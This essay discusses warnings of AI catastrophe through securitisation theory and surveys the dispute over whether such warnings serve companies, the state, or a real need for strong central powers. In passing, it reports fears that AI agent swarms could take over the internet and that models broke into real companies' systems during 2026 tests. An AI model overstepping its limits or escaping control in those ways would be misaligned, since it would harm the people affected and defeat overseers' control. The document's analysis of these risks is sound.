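# Warnings of AI catastrophe and the case for concentrated power

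## What crisis warnings and securitisation are

A crisis warning about artificial intelligence is a public claim that AI could cause a named catastrophe, made to win attention or action. Such warnings come from presidents, ministers, researchers and the leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many warnings include a request for some power to prevent the catastrophe, such as a licensing agency or the authority to halt a project, which an audience then accepts or refuses.

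In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow its work, as Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. He warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards, and he outlined a plan for companies and governments. Two weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, answered warnings of an extinction-level event with a call to "harden and build defenses", according to Ahmed (2026) in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Both treated the danger as serious but proposed different remedies.

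### Black swans and predicted disasters

Politicians and journalists often call a feared disaster a black swan. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb gave the term its present meaning in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he says such an event has three features: it is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly suggests it could happen; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to Europeans' belief, before they reached Australia, that all swans were white.

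A catastrophe that somebody has named in advance does not meet the first criterion for a black swan, that it lie outside what people expect. If a minister warns that AI could bring down the banks, that event is no longer outside the expectations of people who believe the minister. In Taleb's account, the status of an event depends on the observer, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Most of what AI warnings describe better fits the book's glossary entry for a "Mandelbrotian gray swan", a rare event, such as an earthquake or a stock market crash, that people can take into account to some extent but whose properties they cannot fully work out or calculate.

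Loose use of the metaphor has political effects. When the coronavirus spread in early 2020, a Politico headline called it a "black swan" threat to the economy and to President Trump's re-election. The Week's *Is coronavirus really a black swan event?* reported the objection that the metaphor lets governments evade responsibility for keeping people safe. In The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, Taleb complained that the term had become "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us" and said the pandemic was a white swan, which he and others had predicted. In 2020 the label excused a failure to prepare. It could also support a request for very wide powers, on the reasoning that no power can be ruled excessive if nobody can foresee what form a disaster will take.

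Taleb advises making systems robust to error and relying less on prediction. He defines "Black Swan blindness" as underestimating the role of Black Swan events in general and occasionally overestimating a specific one. A vivid AI warning could correct that underestimation or lead people to overestimate the specific risk it describes.

A predicted catastrophe that fails to arrive is also ambiguous evidence, because the warning may have been wrong or may have worked. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before 11 September 2001. The attacks never happen, so nobody thanks the legislator. Pilots resent the inconvenience, and the public may well vote the legislator out for wasting money.

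### The five parts of securitisation

Taleb's concept concerns events. To study the claims that people make about events, political scientists use the theory of securitisation, the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach carries the name Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the theory through its parts, of which five matter here:

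- The referent object is the thing to be protected, which must have a legitimate claim to survival. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the planet's climate.
- The existential threat is the danger to that object's survival.
- The extraordinary measures are actions that bypass normal procedure, such as secrecy, emergency orders or suspended rights.
- The securitising actor is whoever declares the object to be under threat, usually someone with authority.
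- The audience is whoever has to be convinced. It may be the public, or it may be a legislature or another group within the elite.

The theory uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, changes a person's legal status. Likewise, a leader who declares a threat to survival claims a right to act outside the usual rules. This claim can fail, so the Copenhagen School distinguishes the attempt, called a securitising move, from securitisation, which requires the audience to agree that the threat exists and that exceptional measures are necessary.

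A securitising move usually contains a fear appeal, a message meant to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a frightening outcome. An anti-smoking poster is a fear appeal but not a securitising move, because it is meant to change smokers' habits and includes no claim to an exemption from ordinary law.

Securitisation theory does not settle whether a threat is real. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet governments treat road deaths as a fact of life and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The comparison shows that the political response to a danger can be out of proportion to its death toll, but not that terrorism is harmless. An astronomer who reported an approaching asteroid and asked for emergency authority to deflect it would follow the same five parts as a dictator who invented a plot. A charge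 of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater or nearer than the evidence supports, therefore needs evidence about the danger itself, which the theory cannot provide.

Securitisation theory gives a reason for caution about whoever gains the right to act. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver argued that when a state names something a security problem, it claims a special right whose limits the state and its elites define. "Power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control over an issue, Wæver wrote, and self-serving use of it is hard to avoid. The Copenhagen School therefore prefers to move issues back into ordinary politics. Some critics reply that this underrates real dangers to national security. Others think the climate crisis is grave enough to deserve securitisation, because nothing less would mobilise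 the necessary resources. The same disagreement has since arisen over AI.

### Threats, risks and normal politics

A warning can be serious without asking for exceptional powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a scheme adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues that distinguishes ordinary policymaking from two ways of treating AI as a security matter.

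| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker proposes | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What acceptance justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

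Policies for AI fall at different points on this scale. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that requiring developers to report how they trained a large model and how it performed in tests needs no securitisation, since drug makers and the aviation industry already face similar requirements. A system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability would probably need it. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. That programme would presumably need securitisation too. Narayan's call to harden defences, which stresses resilience, is closer to the middle column.

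The risk-based approach also has drawbacks. Threat language keeps a society in a state of crisis and strengthens surveillance, but risk language can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves. Safety margins also have no obvious end date.

Warnings also differ in who they say is in danger. A threat to one nation generally comes with an enemy, which helps to unite the audience. A threat to all humanity involves no rival state, and there is no world government to warn. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, wrote that the original theory expected most activity at the level of states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily construct each other as threats and partly because audiences are hard to find at the level of the whole system. They introduced the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on a larger scale,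 in which one overarching danger organises many smaller ones.

The two levels can support each other. A state that fears AI-designed pathogens may order its own developers to restrict what their models can do in biology, which also makes other countries safer. The two levels can also conflict. A state that sees AI chiefly as a contest with a rival has reason to militarise the technology and cut corners, and in an extreme case a rival might attack its data centres before it could gain a decisive lead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect depends less on who is said to need protection than on how the speaker frames the threat and which measures follow.

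### An example: von der Leyen's speech of September 2023

The best-known warning on behalf of humanity is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of top US labs, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based macrosecuritisation, because it refers to extinction and groups AI with dangers that have prompted exceptional responses. That reading is open to dispute, since the statement proposes no measures and governments manage pandemics partly through routine public health work.

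Four months later, on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement word for word in the European Parliament. She was president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. According to the Commission's text of the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she first said that AI would improve healthcare and productivity and help with climate change, but that there were "very real threats". She then quoted the statement and said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

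Four of the theory's five parts are easy to find. The referent object is humanity, and the threat is extinction. The actor is von der Leyen, who relied on the authority of the "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" behind the statement. The immediate audience is the Parliament, whose consent the Commission needed for its AI law.

Von der Leyen did not call for extraordinary measures. She asked for three things, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which she wanted the Parliament and the member states to adopt as soon as possible. Governance meant a single system within Europe and a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science for governments. Under the third heading, she announced that AI start-ups could train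 their models on Europe's public supercomputers, and said that the Commission would ask companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before the law applied. None of these proposals would suspend a right or bypass a parliament, and one was meant to speed up AI development.

In the terms of the table, von der Leyen described a threat and proposed remedies that belong to risk management and normal politics. She had promised AI legislation in her political guidelines of 2019, long before the extinction statement, so the request cannot have originated with the warning, though the warning may have added urgency. The Parliament and the member states adopted the act in 2024 by the ordinary legislative procedure. One cannot tell from their votes whether they believed in the risk of extinction, because a legislator worried only about biased hiring software had enough reason to vote yes.

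### How American texts frame AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for common framings in 25 "speech acts" from the United States, a term they use for whole documents as well as short statements. The sources were government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and included texts that disagreed with one another. They then used the software Atlas.ti to label passages with 30 codes, most taken from securitisation theory and some added after a first reading, and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

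"Security" came first with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. The pairings of terms are more relevant to requests for power. The code "control" appeared together with "risk" 106 times and with "threat" 14 times; for "regulation" the figures were 66 and 7. These gaps are much wider than the overall difference in frequency, since "risk" is only about three times as common as "threat" in the corpus. Talk of control therefore came mostly in the milder vocabulary. However, "control" can refer to export controls or to keeping a machine in check as easily as to political authority, and the published totals do not separate these senses.

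The contrast is clearest between two official documents. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "risk" made up 42.24% of all codings, "regulation" 20.32% and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the report referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the order was mainly risk-based and the commission's report threat-based, and they attribute the difference chiefly to the two bodies' mandates. They also consider party politics a possible cause, since most of the threat-based documents date from the first Trump administration, but find the evidence inconclusive.

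These figures come from only 25 documents, which the researchers picked by hand, so they cannot support an estimate for American debate as a whole. Government documents had to discuss security, risk or threats to be included, which partly explains why those words are prominent. Long reports also count for more in the totals than a one-sentence statement does. The study measures what speakers wrote, not whether an audience accepted it, so it can identify securitising moves but not successful securitisation. Legal force cannot be judged from vocabulary either. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study, and they favour the risk-based approach they describe.

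### Who would hold the power

Wæver's warning was about states, but in AI, companies may gain power as well. Concentrated control means that a few actors, whether a government, an agency or a small group of companies, hold authority over AI with weak outside checks.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, distinguishes the governmental and corporate forms by dividing AGI into state-grade systems, built for defence and intelligence, and commercial systems, built as products. Those who run state-grade systems answer to their superiors through a secret chain of command, while companies that run commercial systems answer to regulators, customers and public opinion. The scheme is conceptual and Max does not test it on cases, but it indicates where each form is likely to fail. State control escapes scrutiny through secrecy and appeals to national security. Corporate control escapes it when outside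 checks stop working, above all through regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself and not the public. A licence requirement that only the three richest labs could afford to meet would be an example, even if every official involved acted honestly.

The forms can merge, as they would if a government chose a few companies to build AGI in secret and shielded them from competitors. They also differ in whom the warning addresses. A government that warns of catastrophe asks a parliament or the public for power that it will use itself. A company has no police and cannot pass laws, so its leaders must address their warning to a government, and the power they request goes first to that government. Any benefit to the company is indirect and harder to see, and it depends on how officials write the rules.

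## The view that the warnings serve those who issue them

Many people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe by asking who gains from them. Critics who ask this agree that the warnings give someone power that the evidence does not justify, but they disagree about who. Some think the warnings help large AI companies escape scrutiny for harm they already cause, and want governments to act more firmly against those companies. Others think the warnings serve the state, or the few companies close enough to it to shape its rules, and want less regulation.

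### Warnings that serve companies

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the conduct of AI companies with that of the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that reports on automated decision-making. In December 1953, executives of several US cigarette companies met to discuss possible government curbs on smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the scientific findings directly, and other industries later copied them. In a March 2026 court case over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive systems, the companies' experts also said the evidence was too weak. In Kayser-Bril's account, executives do something new when they talk about AI, since even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. They describe a future danger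 so large that present harm looks minor, and they add that only the companies that make these systems can control them.

The evidence for this view is how the people issuing the warnings behaved and when the warnings came. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then stopped work. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Earlier official documents on AI risk, from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, had not mentioned societal collapse. Yet in September 2023 von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts that the chief executives agreed on all this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely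 that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

The conduct may have another explanation. A company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to stop and still not go first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei gave this reason in November 2026 for wanting a law that binds every lab. The timing also fits poorly with Kayser-Bril's account, because von der Leyen asked for quick adoption of the AI Act in the same speech. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the act, but offers no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. And if, as the comparison implies, a company that denies harm is following one playbook and a company that announces harm is following another, no statement by a company could count against the theory.

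*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues more broadly that the warnings hide harms that are already occurring. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, divides the standard argument for extinction risk into three steps. The first is an intelligence explosion, an idea I. J. Good put forward in 1965, in which machines design successively better machines. The second is that this produces superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, and the third is that the superintelligence pursues goals that prove lethal to people. El Louadi compares each step with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no instance of any of them. By contrast, job losses, biased systems and the concentration of power are already observable, and he cites a figure of 90% for the share of computing power that four firms control.

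El Louadi says that confusing these two kinds of risk directs money and attention to governing something that does not exist, and leads the public to accept present harm in order to avoid an apocalypse. He adds that it makes dominant firms look like the only credible guardians of safety, which protects them from antitrust and privacy law. He cites Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who said in November 2025 that three or four companies were gathering unprecedented power in plain sight while the public talked about science fiction.

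This distraction argument depends on attention being scarce, so that time spent on extinction reduces the time left for present harms. El Louadi asserts this without measuring it, and survey experiments have not supported it. More attention to the concentration of power might not help much anyway, since in his own table he rates it as hard to address.

Warnings may also help AI companies raise money. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the claim that AGI will transform society as central to the companies' pitch to investors. Saying that a product might end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors more than it alarms them.

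Critics add that such stories can lead to laws that outlast the alarm. "Panics fade, but laws linger," says an essay in New Humanist, which argues that an elite plays up a threat and legislators who want to be seen to act pass a rushed law that is hard to undo. The essay credits the EU's AI Act with proper votes and clear procedures, but notes that it has periodic reviews and no hard sunset clause, which would end a power on a set date unless legislators renewed it. The essay also warns of weak laws as well as harsh ones, and points out that many technology companies have lobbied against regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole profits from fear.

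Critics can hold this view without accusing anyone of bad faith. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and has a conscience, but objects that his proposals of September 2026 all happened to benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. The proposals would have made other labs adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. One would give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access inside each lab, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have influence because the state sends them and can impose heavy fines, and that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf expects the arrangement to work more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron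 collapsed.

Karpf's remedy is public enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said that the commission could be far more aggressive and hold companies liable for harm. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) likewise rejects both President Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's second plan, published in November 2026, met part of this objection. VandeHei and Allen report that it asked Congress to require audits and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The objection was not fully met, because a company was still drafting the outline of its own regulation.

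### Warnings that serve the state

Critics who want less regulation often call the reaction to AI a technopanic, an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces this one to June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's language models was sentient. ChatGPT was released that November. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, and by June the cover of Time magazine read "The End of Humanity". The paper attributes much of the panic to competition between news outlets, which rewards the most outlandish claims.

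They offer four signs of technopanic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times;
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the machines;
- calls for sweeping control, which may include surveillance of research, military action or global government;
- silence about the costs of what the writer recommends.

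Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2023 he called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that such rhetoric leads officials to adopt rules that stifle useful inventions. They concede that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue calmly.

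The checklist helps identify fear appeals, but it can't show whether a warning is accurate, because an accurate warning about a terrible danger might show all four signs and a dry, inaccurate risk assessment might show none. It is fair to criticize the airstrike proposal for what it would do, regardless of its wording.

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts" the governance of digital technology. An earlier version of the paper, *The Myth of AGI*, traces the doom scenarios to three related fallacies. If Mueller is right, rules written to contain AGI impose real burdens to prevent an impossible event. He and El Louadi both call the catastrophe a distraction, though El Louadi wants governments to focus on the power of large companies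 instead. Unlike an accusation about motive, Mueller's argument addresses the danger itself and can be proved right or wrong by what AI is able to do.

The investor Peter Thiel is similarly suspicious of regulation but does not deny the danger. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he starts from two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Neither novel convincingly explains why people submit. Thiel's answer is that people have had weapons capable of ending civilisation since 1945, and that if they are frightened enough, they will accept a world state they would otherwise refuse. The Antichrist would therefore take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety".

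Thiel applies this to AI by drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that preventing catastrophe from new technologies may require effective global governance. Thiel says a government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a forbidden AI. A world state with that ability would have no outside rival to check it, and nobody could move away from it. Thiel also thinks a society without growth turns nasty and autocratic. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out his reasoning in steps and includes the premise that AI is the only apparent source of technological growth in the near term. If that premise is right, even a successful ban would risk autocracy by cutting off growth.

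Thiel says that people should worry about both Armageddon and the world state, but far more about the world state, because nobody is worried about it. That is a weak reason for the ranking, since people also neglect dangers that are unlikely. VandeHei and Allen report that in November 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Thiel's argument doesn't explain why a pact between states, which leaves them in place, would grow into something that replaces them. Plans for worldwide monitoring of the computing power that trains advanced models come closer to what he fears. According to New Humanist, a 2024 report proposing such a system warned that it could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

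Thiel and Sam Wolfe returned to the subject in "The Pope and the Antichrist", an essay in the August/September 2026 issue of First Things, a religious journal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes their Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and creates harmonised rules. Thiel regards campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who help to build his institutions without knowing it. Lichtenberg objects that nobody can discuss the design of a regulation in good faith once its supporters are said to serve the Antichrist. Thiel's theory also has the first sign on the technopanic checklist, talk of the end times, although he uses it to argue against regulation.

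In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

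Sacks left that post in March 2026 but still chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, and he has since described the mechanism more precisely. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks wrote that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large lab with one family of models can absorb but which do not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. The effect on competition would be the same even if Amodei were entirely sincere. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates usually reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The strength of Sacks's objection depends on where a law sets its threshold, because a rule covering only the most powerful models would spare most of the businesses he has in mind.

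*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks responded to the September proposals by saying the companies can agree not to build superintelligence if they think it is too dangerous. He objected to what they wanted in return, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes a company pay for harm its products cause. He also questioned whether METR, the evaluator that Amodei had suggested placing inside the labs, was independent. Karpf, who wants much more regulation than Sacks does, had the same doubt about METR and also wants companies to be liable for harm. But liability compensates victims after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale its leaders describe.

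### From motive to falsehood

The critics have interests too, and if an interest were enough to discredit a claim, their arguments would fail along with the warnings they attack. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company with government contracts, and has backed dozens of AI companies, so the people he casts as the Antichrist's helpers often want to regulate his investments. Lee (2025) notes in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to the president. Thierer and Barkley, two of the three people who wrote the technopanic paper, work for the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute respectively, which both argue for light regulation. AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute campaign on present harms, and they compete with those who warn of extinction for the attention of the same officials.

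It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because the speaker gains from it. A roofer who reports a leak stands to make money from the repair, but the roof may still leak. The motive does make the warning weaker evidence. Suppose someone initially gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. A disinterested scientist would warn nine times in ten if it were real and three times in ten if it were not, so a warning from that scientist raises the chance to 25%. A company that profits from alarm might warn nine times in ten either way, so its warning neither raises nor lowers the 10% chance. Learning more requires evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as experiments, incidents or the judgement of people with nothing to gain.

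Some of those who warn have little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured computer scientists in the field, have both called for urgent action, and neither runs a frontier lab. According to VandeHei and Allen, Axios reported just before Thanksgiving 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Those employees could lose money if their companies acted on that view. A determined critic can explain this away too. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and prompted new demands for reform, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). That claim needs evidence that someone organised the resignation.

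Whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it is true. Yudkowsky could sincerely believe his warnings and be wrong, and an executive could repeat a true warning only to impress investors. Lichtenberg finds the fit between Thiel's theology and his investments "too perfect to ignore" but thinks the theology may be genuine. People tend to find an argument more convincing when it suits them, so a false warning can spread among people who all believe it. Kayser-Bril gives a similar account of how the industry settled on its message.

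The accusation of self-interest also assumes that warnings benefit those who issue them. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by autumn 2026 lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first plan, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law. This does not clear the companies, since a self-interested strategy can fail. Evidence on lobbying and costs is needed to determine whether they gain from the particular rules they request.

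### Premises that 2026 overtook

Several of these arguments relied on facts about AI that have changed. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design, and he took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though he acknowledged that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI now plays a part in AI research, but the prospect of an intelligence explosion remains in dispute. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

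El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns was weak from the start. He pointed out that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any such test have to shrink as models approach the maximum score.

He also described current models as narrow, but according to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. His claim that strategic misbehaviour was purely hypothetical is also harder to maintain after models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, though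 these break-ins fall far short of lethal misalignment. He thought a speculative bubble was inflating the fear, but Karpf notes that Anthropic has since had two consecutive profitable quarters. Investors may still be paying too much, but revenue no longer lags as clearly as it did.

Kayser-Bril's remark that no executive kept to the 2023 moratorium is still true, but Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had put back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. The sacrifice was modest, and *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

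The arguments about power do not depend on AI being weak. Audits are a fixed cost however capable a model is, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at the lab is a poor check whether or not the system is dangerous. Thiel already assumes that the technology may be dangerous when he objects to worldwide monitoring. El Louadi's worry about the few firms that control most of the computing power becomes more serious if their models can do research and find flaws in encryption. In that case, though, he can no longer claim that concern about extinction distracts from that concentration, because both concerns are about the same firms and machines.

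## The view that the danger is real and needs strong central powers

Many of those who warn of AI catastrophe want strong central powers because they believe nothing weaker would work. They argue that with some dangerous technologies, many people or companies could each cause a disaster, so the restraint of most of them would protect nobody. Amodei applied this reasoning to his own industry in November 2026. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wrote that even if most frontier labs operated safely, a single company that defected would put the public at risk.

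### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, whose work Thiel draws on for his picture of worldwide monitoring, generalised this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and nobody knows how to undo an invention.

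His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a state can easily produce. Suppose physicists had found instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Cities would then be in danger even if very few people wanted to destroy one. If a million people had the means and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion that year would be about 63%.

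The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom writes, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

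- States cannot police their populations closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when they think their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers whether people could escape the danger by halting technological development or changing human motives. He thinks a general halt is neither realistic nor desirable, though slowing particular dangerous technologies may help. Changing motives would do too little, because even if nine in ten would-be destroyers changed their minds, the rest could still act. The remaining options are preventive policing by the state, to stop individuals and small groups, and global governance, to restrain states, which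 might otherwise race to strike first or shelter a banned project. To show how far the policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, while computers screen the recordings for forbidden activity.

Bostrom does not recommend building this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, he argues, that would not settle the matter, because a government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny, which would also be a catastrophe. Even a surveillance system kept in reserve would carry that risk, since somebody could later switch it on. His argument therefore gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but other reasons may outweigh it.

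The hypothesis also does not establish that AI is a black ball. AI would fit Bostrom's description if a model that anyone could download gave small groups the ability to make a pandemic pathogen. It would fit more loosely if a careless developer could lose control of a system powerful enough to do lasting harm, in which case no one would need a destructive motive.

### How much evidence a large danger needs

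Nobody can run a trial of a civilisation-ending technology, so supporters of precaution have to explain why people should act on incomplete evidence. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, offers the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

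Price argues that the burden of proof falls on the side whose error would do more harm. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one may kill them. A criminal court tolerates the opposite mistake and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that if AI might kill everyone, the burden falls on those who want to set the concern aside, and they need to be extremely sure.

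Price illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned that cold could make the seals fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for a delay. Their managers at first agreed, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers there put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

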